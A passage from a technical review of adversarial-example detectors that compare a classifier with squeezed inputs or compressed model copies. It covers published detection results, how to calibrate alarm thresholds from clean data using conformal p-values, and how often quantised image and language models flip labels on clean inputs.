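The L1 score doesn't record which classes gained and which lost. *HAWKEYE* (Koo, Roth and Bagchi, 2019) uses this information by training a small network to recognise suspicious patterns of change.

Their detector first rounds each pixel value v down to a multiple of a step size s, so that v becomes s · ⌊v/s⌋. With s = 64, a pixel of 180 becomes 128. The detector then runs the classifier on the original image x and the rounded image x_q, and subtracts the raw scores:

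Z(x) = G(x) − G(x_q).

For a classifier with three classes, Z might be (−2, 2, 0) for one image and (2, −1, −1) for another. The absolute values add up to 4 for both, but a network that receives all three numbers can learn to flag only one of the images. When the model is very confident, raw scores also show changes that barely affect the probabilities. A four-layer network turns Z into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the image if that number is above 0.5.

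Koo and colleagues trained this network on clean images and on versions altered with the fast gradient sign method at varying strengths. With s = 64, it caught 72% of ImageNet attacks that changed each pixel by 2 levels out of 255, 93% at 4 levels and 99% at 8. It also wrongly flagged about 18% of clean images. On MNIST, the network wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean images, and caught 17% of attacks at 2 levels and at least 98% at 8 levels or more.

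In Koo and colleagues' comparison, feature squeezing reached a similarly high detection rate only at false-positive rates of 17.9% on MNIST and 80.8% on ImageNet. On MNIST, the AUROC was 0.99 for Hawkeye and 0.96 for feature squeezing. On ImageNet, it was 0.97 for Hawkeye and 0.43 for feature squeezing, which is worse than guessing and far below the 0.942 that Xu and colleagues measured with their own squeezers, classifier and attacks. Koo and colleagues tested only the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. Feature squeezing performs worst on this kind of attack, and Hawkeye had been trained on it.

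To reduce false alarms, Koo and colleagues combined two detectors with step sizes of 64 and 128 and flagged an image only if both detectors flagged it. Feature squeezing's maximum rule, by contrast, needs only one squeezer to flag an image. The false-positive rate fell to 0.2% on MNIST, about what two independent detectors would produce (3.8% × 5.1%). On ImageNet, it fell only to 8.8%, while independent detectors would have produced about 3.5%, so the two detectors often flagged the same clean images. The combination also missed more weak attacks. At 2 levels on ImageNet, about 40% of all attempts fooled the classifier and went undetected.

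Li and Shoukry (2025) point out in *KoALA* that detectors trained on known attacks can perform worse on new ones. Koo and colleagues left out JSMA and DeepFool and didn't report results for Carlini-Wagner attacks, so their figures don't show how large this drop would be. A detector can also miss a familiar attack if the attack's strength doesn't suit the step size. On MNIST, the detector with s = 16 caught every attack at 8 levels but only 7% at 16 levels, although its training had included attacks of up to 32 levels.

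Koo and colleagues also tested Hawkeye on images that were darker than normal or had black dots like dirt on a lens. It flagged 82% of the darkened ImageNet photographs and 78% of those with dots. They see this as a sign that it can detect unfamiliar distortions. But a photograph taken at night or through a dirty lens is not an attack, so an operator looking for attacks would have to count these alarms as false.

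### Feature squeezing against DNNShield

Samavatian and colleagues compared feature squeezing with their own detector, DNNShield, which drops weights from the network according to the model's confidence. They recalibrated feature squeezing for each network on their own clean and adversarial images. The table shows detection rates for some of the attacks. In each pair, the first figure is for attacks that target the class next to the correct one in the list, and the second is for attacks that target the least likely class. The lower κ was 10 on VGG16 and 30 on ResNet50, and the higher κ was 70 on VGG16 and 140 on ResNet50.

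| Attack | VGG16: squeezing | VGG16: DNNShield | ResNet50: squeezing | ResNet50: DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels (κ = 5) | 100%, 100% | 67%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 82%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, squared change, lower κ | 84%, 100% | 91%, 100% | 89%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, squared change, higher κ | 6%, 9% | 84%, 96% | 48%, 67% | 89%, 98% |
| EAD, L1 version, lower κ | 78%, 100% | 91%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 100% |
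| EAD, L1 version, higher κ | 4%, 4% | 78%, 93% | 46%, 81% | 88%, 84% |
| Reported average, all attacks | 55% | 86% | 79% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 6% | 6% | 3% | 6% |

DNNShield's advantage over feature squeezing comes entirely from the strongest attacks. In the ten settings with κ of 30 or less, feature squeezing catches an average of 91% of attacks on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet50, and DNNShield catches 91% and 96%. In the four settings with higher κ, feature squeezing averages 6% on VGG16 and 61% on ResNet50, while DNNShield averages 88% and 90%. An attack with a large enough margin can survive squeezing of the input, just as it can survive compression of the network.

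DNNShield's developers ran this comparison and chose the attacks, including the confident ones they designed it to catch. An independent test with a different mix of attacks could produce quite different averages. Feature squeezing also had half as many false alarms on ResNet50, so a lower threshold would have narrowed the gap there, but the collapse on VGG16 at κ = 70 is too large for the threshold to explain.

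In the same tests, feature squeezing caught far more attacks on both networks than the fixed compressed copy with approximate multipliers, and it raised far fewer false alarms. However, it needs four runs of the model for each input, compared with two for the copy.

### A 2025 detector that changes both

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas pair the original network with one retrained on compressed images. Their detector runs several noisy versions of each input through both networks. Its score is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two networks' lists of class distances. It flagged 97% to 100% of attacked images across seven attacks and three image datasets.

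These figures aren't directly comparable with those for feature squeezing, though they look far better. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas chose the threshold so that all their clean test images would pass, so the absence of false alarms on those images is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on new ones. They also don't appear to have rerun feature squeezing. Most of their figures for it match those Xu and colleagues published, but for the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet they give 99.6%, while Xu and colleagues measured 43.4%.

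Their detector may also respond to any adversarial alteration, whether or not it changes the label. At the attack strength they describe for CIFAR-10, the ordinary network still classified 62.7% of the fast gradient sign images correctly, yet the detector reportedly flagged all the images from this attack. If both tests used the same attack strength, the detector flagged even the images that failed to fool the network, whereas feature squeezing flagged only 20% to 25% of failed attacks. This could give early warning of an attacker, but harmless camera noise might also trigger the detector.

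Feature squeezing remains a common baseline for new detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, uses it with only a 2-by-2 median filter and a threshold that allows a 20% false-positive rate on the training data. This version is simpler than the one Xu and colleagues recommend and much more prone to false alarms.

### Choosing which side to change

Altering the input has an advantage over compressing the model when the operator can't access the model's weights. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) describes a vendor that supplies a neural network for a microcontroller as a compiled program. The buyer can't extract the weights to make a compressed copy, but can run the program on an altered input. But the extra runs may take too long on such a small chip, and *AdvScan* measures the chip's power consumption instead.

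A compressed copy is easier to apply to other kinds of data than a squeezer, because the same rounding works on any network's weights, while a squeezer has to suit the input. Text has no colour levels to reduce, for example, but Xu and colleagues suggest that correcting the spelling could serve the same purpose, as could lowering the sampling rate for speech.

| | Changing the input (feature squeezing) | Changing the model (one compressed copy) |
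|---|---|---|
| What changes | Colour levels or fine detail in the image | Precision or number of weights, sometimes activations |
| Extra runs per input | Two or three at full size, one per squeezer | One, often cheaper than a full run |
| Access needed | Ability to run the model and read its probabilities | The weights, or a copy from the developer |
| Data types | Mainly images; other data need their own squeezers | Any data the model accepts; published tests cover images and speech |
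| Known weak case | Confident attacks (4% caught on VGG16) and the fast gradient sign method on colour photographs (21% on CIFAR-10) | Attacks that transfer to the copy, especially confident ones |

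## Setting the alarm threshold from clean inputs

An operator can set the alarm threshold using only clean inputs, by choosing what share of them may raise an alarm. This choice controls the false alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown.

### The procedure

1. Choose the copy, the divergence score and all other settings, and change nothing afterwards.
2. Collect clean inputs like those expected in use, with the same sources, mix of subjects and preparation. Leave out anything that either network saw in training.
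3. Split them at random into a calibration set and a check set.
4. Run the calibration set through both networks and record the scores.
5. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate and read off the threshold.
6. Count the alarms on the check set.

Networks usually have larger margins on their training inputs, so divergence scores on those inputs tend to be smaller. A threshold taken from training data would be too low and raise too many alarms on new inputs. Some quantisation tools also use sample inputs to choose the range of values the low-bit grid covers, and those samples don't belong in the set used to calibrate the threshold either.

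In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) used separate images to build, calibrate and check a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a single network. They built it with 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used another 5,000 to put its two scores on a common scale. They then set the threshold on 5,000 test images and checked it on the other 5,000. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% and measured 5.58% on the check set.

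If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the check results, the check set has become part of the calibration and the operator needs a new one. If the model or its copy is updated, the operator has to start again, because the old scores no longer apply. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing filters, recommends collecting a fresh clean set after every such update.

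The tolerable false-positive rate depends mainly on what happens after an alarm. In an example from Bista and colleagues, a security team receives 50,000 emails a day. At a rate of 1%, its analysts receive about 500 legitimate emails, and at 1.5%, about 750. If the team can review only 100, it needs a rate of at most 0.2%.

### What the detection rate depends on

Setting a threshold to flag 1% of clean inputs doesn't determine how many attacks a detector will catch. Even a detector that scores inputs at random would have such a threshold, but it would catch only 1% of attacks. Bista and colleagues calibrated three language models to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. All three stayed below the limit, but a fine-tuned BERT model caught 99.5% of the phishing and spam, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 87.5% and GPT-4o caught 56.4%.

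Adversarial inputs are therefore still useful for testing, and for deciding whether to accept a higher false-positive rate. The table shows how Yun and colleagues' detector performed against the fast gradient sign method. The last two columns give the share of inputs that the whole system handled correctly. It handles a clean image correctly if the classifier is right and the detector doesn't flag it, and an adversarial image correctly if the detector flags it or the classifier is right anyway.

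| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Handled correctly if 1% of inputs are attacks | Handled correctly if 50% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 91.6% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 84.7% | 90.9% |

When attacks are rare, the strictest setting does best by this measure, even though it misses 42% of them. The measure treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, but many operators would not. Every column except the first could change with a different attack.

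### Three threshold rules

People usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, as *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes, but three rules can replace this guesswork.

**Mean plus k standard deviations.** The operator calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the clean scores and sets the threshold at μ + kσ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, k = 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and k = 3 gives 0.13%. The rule needs few clean inputs because it assumes the shape of the distribution, but these rates are wrong if that assumption is wrong. For an arbitrary distribution, the false-positive rate is only guaranteed to be at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 10% for k = 3.

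The operator can set the threshold at an empirical quantile of the clean scores, so that the tolerated share of them lies above it. With 200 scores and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the third-largest score, which leaves two above it. This method works for any score distribution, but it sets the threshold slightly too low on average. A new clean score is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 positions around the 200 sorted scores, and three of those positions are above the threshold. The expected false-positive rate is therefore 3/201, or about 1.5%.

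**The conformal p-value.** This rule corrects the count. For a new input x with score s(x), and clean calibration scores s₁ to sₙ, the p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most the target rate α. With 199 calibration scores, an input that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/200 = 0.005. If one calibration score is at least as high, the p-value is 0.01, and if two are, it is 0.015. With a target of 1%, the detector therefore flags an input only if it scores above the second largest calibration score. In general, the threshold is the k-th largest score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. A target of 1% needs at least 99 clean inputs, and 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, k is 0 and the detector never raises an alarm.

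Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this rule for detecting outliers in general. For a clean input, it guarantees that

P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α.

The p-value is not the probability that the input is clean. It only ranks the input against the calibration set.

The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new clean score to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source meet this condition. A thousand consecutive frames from one video do not meet it if the detector will later be used on other videos, because the frames resemble each other more than they resemble frames from those videos. The condition also fails if the data change after deployment.

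### How many clean inputs are enough

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With any one set, the true false-positive rate can be higher or lower than the target. Bates and colleagues describe this variation with a result from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If the clean scores are independent and continuous, so that no two are equal, and the threshold is the k-th largest of n scores, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

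For each calibration score, some share of all possible clean inputs would score higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The false-positive rate at the k-th largest score is the k-th smallest of these n shares, so it follows a Beta distribution.

The table shows the range that contains the true rate for 95% of calibration sets.

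| Clean inputs | Target 1%: k | Target 1%: true rate | Target 5%: k | Target 5%: true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–3.6% | 5 | 1.6–9.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.1–2.8% | 10 | 2.4–8.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.7% | 50 | 3.7–6.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | 500 | 4.6–5.4% |

The relative error in the false-alarm rate depends mostly on k, the number of clean inputs that trigger the alarm. It is roughly 1/√k, or about 32% for k = 10 and 10% for k = 100. Lowering the target rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times as many clean inputs to keep the same relative error. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 clean inputs. At a 1% target, that minimum gives k = 10, so the relative error is still about 32%.

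Yun and colleagues measured this variation by repeatedly drawing smaller calibration sets from their 5,000 images, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. With 100 images, the rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, close to the 2.1 that the Beta distribution predicts. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was 0.25 points, well below the predicted 0.44. The larger sets shared many of the same images, so they varied less than independently collected sets would.

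The check set also has sampling error. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% for feature squeezing on ImageNet but measured 8.33%. The half of their clean photographs used to set the threshold and the half used to check it each contributed an error of about 1 percentage point, or about 1.5 points combined. Chance alone would produce an excess of 3.3 points only once or twice in a hundred trials, so something else may have contributed.

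An operator who needs more certainty can pick a stricter threshold. If the threshold is the kth largest of n clean scores, the probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds the target α equals the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most k − 1. With 1,000 clean inputs and a 1% target, the tenth largest score has a 46% chance of giving a true rate above 1%. The sixth largest score reduces that chance to 7%, but the expected false-positive rate falls to 0.6% and the detector will miss more attacks. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a bisection search to find such a threshold. To be 90% sure of staying below 1%, the operator needs at least 230 clean inputs, because with fewer, even the highest clean score is too low a threshold.

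These calculations apply to a target chosen in advance. If the operator wants to move the threshold later, the limit on the false-alarm rate has to hold for every threshold, and Bates and colleagues show how to calculate such a limit. With 1,000 clean inputs and the threshold at the 25th largest score, the expected false-alarm rate is 2.5%. The operator can be 90% sure that the true rate is below 3.1% if the limit covers only this threshold, or below about 3.8% if it covers all thresholds.

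The rule of three gives a quick estimate for very low false-positive rates. If a fixed threshold raises no alarm on n independent clean inputs, the true false-positive rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because a true rate of r produces no alarms with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r = 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 clean inputs without an alarm. The same limit applies to a threshold set at the highest of n calibration scores. For example, a detector that raises no alarm on the 1,000 clean images used to set its threshold could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

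### Judging a batch of inputs

If a system can wait and judge many inputs together, the operator can limit the share of alarms that are false without knowing how common attacks are. Given p-values for m inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, then flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values from continuous scores, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below α.

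This procedure needs a large calibration set. With a batch of 1,000 inputs and α = 10%, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0001. A calibration set of 1,000 can't produce a p-value below about 0.001, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. With 10,000 calibration inputs, it can flag a single input that scores above every clean one.

Testing only whether the batch contains any attack is riskier, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to have low scores, every clean input in the batch looks more suspicious. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that its false-alarm rate, meant to be 5%, is 20.5% when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times as large.

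### Why a normal distribution misleads

Divergence scores can't be negative. They are close to zero on most clean inputs but much higher on a few. A normal distribution fits such scores badly because it is symmetric and has very little probability far from its mean.

For their speech-recognition detector, Pizarro and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the scores of 200 clean English recordings. Each score was the average difference between the transcripts the model produced in three number formats. For the CTC model trained in FP32, the mean was 0.17 and the standard deviation 1.75. They don't state the unit, but it must be percentage points of word error. If the values were fractions, clean transcripts would often differ by more than their whole length, yet the model's accuracy hardly changed between formats.

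Pizarro and colleagues see these figures as a sign that clean scores stay close to zero. Most probably do, but some must be large, because the standard deviation is ten times the mean. Since no score is negative, the average of the squared scores, σ² + μ², can't exceed the largest score times the mean, μ. The largest score must therefore be at least (σ² + μ²)/μ, or about 18.

They don't report a threshold, so this section uses three standard deviations above the mean as an illustration. The table shows this threshold for the three models they give figures for.

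| Model and training format | Mean ± standard deviation | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Largest clean score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, FP32 | 0.17 ± 1.75 | 5.42 | about 18 |
| Whisper, FP16 | 0.11 ± 1.57 | 4.82 | about 22 |
| seq2seq, BF16 | 0.61 ± 4.23 | 13.30 | about 30 |

For each model, at least one of the 200 clean recordings would have raised an alarm, a rate of at least 0.5%. A normal distribution predicts 0.13%. The fitted curve for the CTC model also puts 46% of clean scores below zero, although scores cannot be negative.

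A single wrong word can raise an alarm. Suppose a ten-word recording produces the same transcript in two formats and a transcript with one word changed in the third. Two of the three pairs of transcripts differ by 10%, so the score is (0 + 10 + 10)/3 = 6.67, which is above the threshold of 5.42. The same mistake scores 5.56 in a 12-word recording, which still raises an alarm, but 5.13 in a 13-word recording, which passes. The fitted threshold is therefore stricter for short recordings, although the operator never chose to make it so.

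The threshold is also unstable, because a single recording can change it a lot. For example, a made-up set of 197 zeros, two scores of 5.1 and one of 23.8 matches the CTC figures. Without the 23.8 score, the mean would be 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.51, so the threshold would fall from 5.42 to 1.58. One changed word would then trigger an alarm in any recording of up to 42 words.

The poor fit matters when choosing a threshold, but it does not affect the AUROC figures that Pizarro and colleagues report, which depend on how the scores rank. Using quantiles avoids the assumption about shape, but only three of the 200 clean recordings have non-zero scores, so they provide very little information about how large clean scores can get. Collecting more clean recordings would remedy this.

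### Ties

Quantiles also work poorly on the same made-up scores. With a target of 5%, k is 10, and the tenth largest score is 0. The detector flags everything above 0, which is only 1.5% of the recordings. Any lower threshold would flag every recording, so no threshold gives a rate near 5%.

A detector that checks for label mismatch with one compressed copy gives every input a score of 0 or 1, so the only useful rule is to flag every mismatch. The false-positive rate is then the fraction of clean inputs on which the network and its copy disagree. The operator can measure this rate but can't adjust it without changing the copy. If 50 of 1,000 clean inputs produce a mismatch, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

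The conformal rule remains valid when scores are equal, but it can become very cautious. In this example, every mismatch has a p-value of 51/1,001, or 5.1%. With a target of 5%, the detector never raises an alarm, and with a target of 6%, it flags every mismatch. The Beta distribution is also no longer exact, but according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the detector still passes clean inputs at least as reliably as the distribution predicts.

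Bista and colleagues got tied scores because Claude Sonnet 4 gave their emails only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. For Claude, the conformal rule gave a false-positive rate of 0.8% whether the target was 1% or 5%. For GPT-4o, the results were identical for every target from 0.1% to 1%.

A threshold tuned on 1,705 legitimate validation emails did worse. It was meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails but flagged 4.0% with Claude's scores. Chance can't explain this, since a true rate of 4% would have produced about 68 alarms on the validation emails instead of 17. One possible cause is that the alarm rule flags scores equal to the threshold as well as those above it. This makes a negligible difference with continuous scores, but with only 11 possible scores it can flag many more emails.

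There are several ways to get more distinct scores:

- A graded score such as L1 distance can rank the mismatches, so that the detector flags only the largest.
- With 20 copies, the share that change the label can take 21 values instead of two.
- Averaging repeated runs helps if the model's output varies. When Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o instead of using one, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. Detection rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the false-positive rate still at 0.5%.
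- Random tie-breaking lets the detector flag only some of the inputs that share a score. For GPT-4o without averaging, this raised detection from 56.4% to 80.0%, at a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

The last option makes some decisions depend on a random number, as 17.2% of the GPT-4o decisions did in Bista and colleagues' test. Someone who submits the same input twice may get different answers. This is hard to justify to users, and an attacker could exploit it.

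### Separate thresholds for classes or confidence levels

The false-positive rate can vary widely between classes even when the overall rate is 1%. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the detector flags 6% of the clean photographs in one class and 0.44% in each of the others. The average is about 1%, but users who mostly submit photographs from the first class will see up to six times as many false alarms as the operator intended.

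The operator can instead set one threshold per group, comparing each input only with calibration inputs from the same group. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) defines a method as conditionally valid if its guarantee holds within every subset of inputs that has a non-zero probability. No practical calibration set can cover every subset, so the operator must choose a few groups that matter. Because the true class of a new input is unknown, the detector must assign the input to a group using something it can compute, such as the full model's predicted class or confidence.

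Grouping inputs by confidence may also improve detection. For example, 1% of clean inputs might have an L1 distance above 0.60 when the full model's top probability is low, but above only 0.02 when it exceeds 0.99. A single threshold of 0.40 would miss an attack with a distance of 0.10 and a top probability above 0.99, while a separate threshold of 0.02 for such confident inputs would catch it. DNNShield drops more weights for more confident predictions, with a similar aim.

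Separate thresholds require more data, because the sample sizes in the table above apply to each group separately. Splitting 1,000 clean inputs evenly between ten classes leaves 100 per class. At a 1% target, each threshold is then the highest score in its class, and the chance that at least one class has a true false-positive rate above 3% is about 39%. Collecting 1,000 clean inputs for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet would take a million photographs. For a rare class that makes up 0.1% of the inputs, the operator has to collect about 100,000 inputs to find 100 examples.

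Setting a separate threshold for each of four or five confidence bands takes fewer clean inputs than setting one for each of hundreds of classes. Fewer still are needed if the operator divides each score by the typical clean score at that confidence level and uses a single threshold for the result. The operator has to estimate the typical scores from clean inputs outside the calibration set, and the guarantee then covers only the overall false-alarm rate, not the rate at each confidence level.

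## Which clean inputs raise false alarms, and how many

The number of false alarms depends on how often the compressed model disagrees with the full model on clean inputs, so the compressed model's accuracy is a poor predictor of that number.

### What accuracy hides

Suppose the full model classifies 76.0% of a test set correctly and the compressed copy 75.5%. If the copy gives the same wrong label wherever the full model is wrong, and also misclassifies another 0.5% of the inputs, the two disagree on that 0.5%. If they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 24.0% + 24.5% = 48.5%. A detector that flags every label mismatch could therefore have a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.5% to 48.5%.

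A compressed copy can change many labels with little change in accuracy, because the right answers it gains offset the ones it loses. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, made an 8-bit copy of the image classifier ResNet-50 that changed the label of about 320 of 7,854 photographs. A label-mismatch detector would have raised a false alarm on all of them. The copy's accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, because it got 114 photographs wrong that the original had got right, and 102 right that the original had got wrong. On the remaining 104 or so, it replaced one wrong label with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

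### Image classifiers under four converters

A converter is a program that turns a trained network into a form that a particular phone, server or graphics card can run, often reducing it to 8 bits. Rane converted four ImageNet classifiers and a model that judges the sentiment of sentences with ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, following each tool's documentation. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same label as the original on every input, so the disagreements came from lower precision rather than from conversion itself.

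The table shows some of the 8-bit results. The last column compares two copies from the same converter, which used a different set of 256 sample images to choose the range of each copy's 8-bit grid.

| Network and converter | Labels that differ from the original | Change in accuracy (points) | Labels that differ between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| ResNet-50, ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
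| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50, TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| DeiT tiny, ONNX Runtime | 9.73% | −0.80 | 11.18% |
| MobileNetV3, ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 | 9.33% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |

The ResNet-50 copy made with ONNX Runtime lost the least accuracy, but it would raise about 1.7 times as many false alarms as the LiteRT copy. Only four of the 14 main image conversions clearly kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original, and all four changed more than 2% of the labels. An ordinary accuracy check would catch the worst copies, such as the EfficientNet one. The photographs came from 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Rane expects more disagreement on the full set.

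A 16-bit copy is much quieter. TensorRT's 16-bit conversions changed between 0.13% and 0.33% of the image labels and none of the sentence labels.

When a compressed copy kept its accuracy, most of the labels that changed were on images with small margins. With DeiT tiny and LiteRT, 84% of the changes were in the 10% of images with the smallest margins. That works out to false alarms on about 31% of those low-margin images, compared with 0.65% of the others. When a copy lost a lot of accuracy, labels also changed on images that had been classified confidently, and the margin predicted the changes less well.

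Small differences in probability can change the predicted label. For one of the photographs, the original ResNet-50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, while the LiteRT copy gave them 0.12 and 0.16. A label-mismatch test flags this photograph, but a test with an L1 threshold of 0.50 probably would not.

Requiring two copies to disagree with the full model removes fewer false alarms than it would if the copies changed labels independently. If the ExecuTorch and LiteRT copies of ResNet-50 were independent, both would change the label of the same photograph 0.06% of the time. Rane found a rate of 1.9%, about 32 times as high. At that rate, nearly four-fifths of the first copy's false alarms would remain after adding the second. These two converters use similar arithmetic, but every pair of ResNet-50 copies overlapped at least 6.8 times as often as chance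 would predict.

Leaving one sensitive type of operation at full precision does not prevent all the label changes either. Rane tried this with the ONNX Runtime copies, one type at a time, and no type restored more than 61% of the changed labels on any image classifier. On ResNet-50, just choosing new sample images restored 41%, although it also changed other labels.

### Language models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with their quantised versions on seven sets of test questions. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 43% on MMLU, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. A label-mismatch detector flags those changes too, so its false-positive rate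 can be well above the published flip rate.

Compression changed more answers on harder questions. One 4-bit method changed 8% to 16% of the answers on MMLU but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier set about everyday physical tasks. On school mathematics problems that required several steps, 12% to 30% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

For free text, the detector can compare the two models' choices of each next token, which is a word or part of a word. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) made this comparison for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, giving both models the same preceding text at every step. The share of tokens on which the top choice changed was close to the average total variation, which is half the L1 distance. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for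 95% of the copies. So if the average L1 distance on clean text is 0.10, the copy changes roughly 5% of the choices.

KL divergence is harder to convert into a share of changed choices, because that share grows with the square root of the divergence and the conversion factor depends on the model and the text. The factors that Almeida Felicio measured give 1.3% to 5.7% changed choices at an average KL divergence of 0.01, and about 4% to 19% at 0.108, the median for 4-bit rounding. An operator who knows only a copy's published KL divergence therefore can't predict its false alarms on different text. Because of the square root, a drop in KL divergence also overstates the drop in changed choices. Training a model to tolerate quantisation cut the KL divergence to 29–57% of its original value, but cut the number of changed choices only to 55–77% of the original number.

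The number of changed choices doesn't determine how much accuracy a compressed copy loses. Almeida Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that changed nearly the same share of its choices on mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

A detector that flags a whole answer whenever any token differs would raise too many false alarms to be useful at these rates. If the compressed copy changes 2% of token choices and the changes are independent, a 200-token answer has a 98% chance of containing at least one change. Changes tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but still far too high. The detector needs a score for the whole answer, such as the average L1 distance, with a threshold set from clean answers of similar length.

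Compression may not cause all of the disagreement between a model and its compressed copy. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies how far small decision models can shrink, cites work that first subtracts the changes caused by a different engine, a restart or a different batch size. It measures the same baseline for its own model. Almeida Felicio found that a median of 1.16% of token choices were exact ties between the top two when the scores had 16-bit BF16 precision. Before attributing disagreement to compression, a builder should compare the full model with itself under the conditions expected in use. For Rane's image classifiers, changing the batch size or the number of processor threads changed no labels.

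### Inputs that the model gets wrong

Clean inputs that the full model misclassifies are the most likely to raise false alarms, because their margins tend to be small. Wang and colleagues' mutation tests show how closely these inputs resemble attacks by counting how often randomly damaged copies of the model change an input's label. The table gives the average label change rates for CIFAR-10 at the tests' lowest mutation rate, 0.3%.

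| Images | Label change rate |
|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | 2.2% |
| Substitute attack | 10.4% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 14.1% |
| Clean, misclassified | 18.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 19.8% |
| JSMA | 28.7% |
| DeepFool | 30.8% |

A threshold low enough to catch most fast gradient sign images will therefore also flag many clean images that the network misclassifies. With neuron activation inverse, the label change rate was slightly better at separating misclassified clean images from correctly classified ones (AUROC 0.919) than at detecting fast gradient sign images (0.896). Misclassified and fast gradient sign images are easier to tell apart when the inputs are handwritten digits. At a mutation rate of 1%, misclassified digits changed labels 14.6% of the time, compared with 47.6% for fast gradient sign images.

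Wang and colleagues' false-positive rate of 26.0% on CIFAR-10 leaves out the misclassified clean images, which they count as adversarial. These made up 9.5% of the test set. If the detector flagged them at its average detection rate of 90.6%, the rate over all clean images would be

0.905 × 26.0% + 0.095 × 90.6% ≈ 32%.

An operator who is looking for attacks should use this higher figure.

Language models follow the same pattern. In the next table, the figure before the slash is the percentage of the original model's correct MMLU answers that changed after quantisation, and the second is the percentage of its incorrect answers that changed.

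| Model | LLM.int8(), 8 bits | SmoothQuant, 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b chat | 4.7 / 7.9 | 16.9 / 24.5 | 8.5 / 14.9 |
| Llama2-70b chat | 3.0 / 7.2 | 3.1 / 8.2 | 3.8 / 9.5 |
| Yi-34b chat | 1.6 / 7.8 | 36.4 / 55.2 | 3.4 / 12.7 |

Across all the models and methods that Dutta and colleagues list, wrong answers changed between 1.4 and 4.9 times as often as right ones. The false-positive rate depends on more than the number of bits. On Yi-34b, one 8-bit method changed over a third of the right answers, far more than the 4-bit method.

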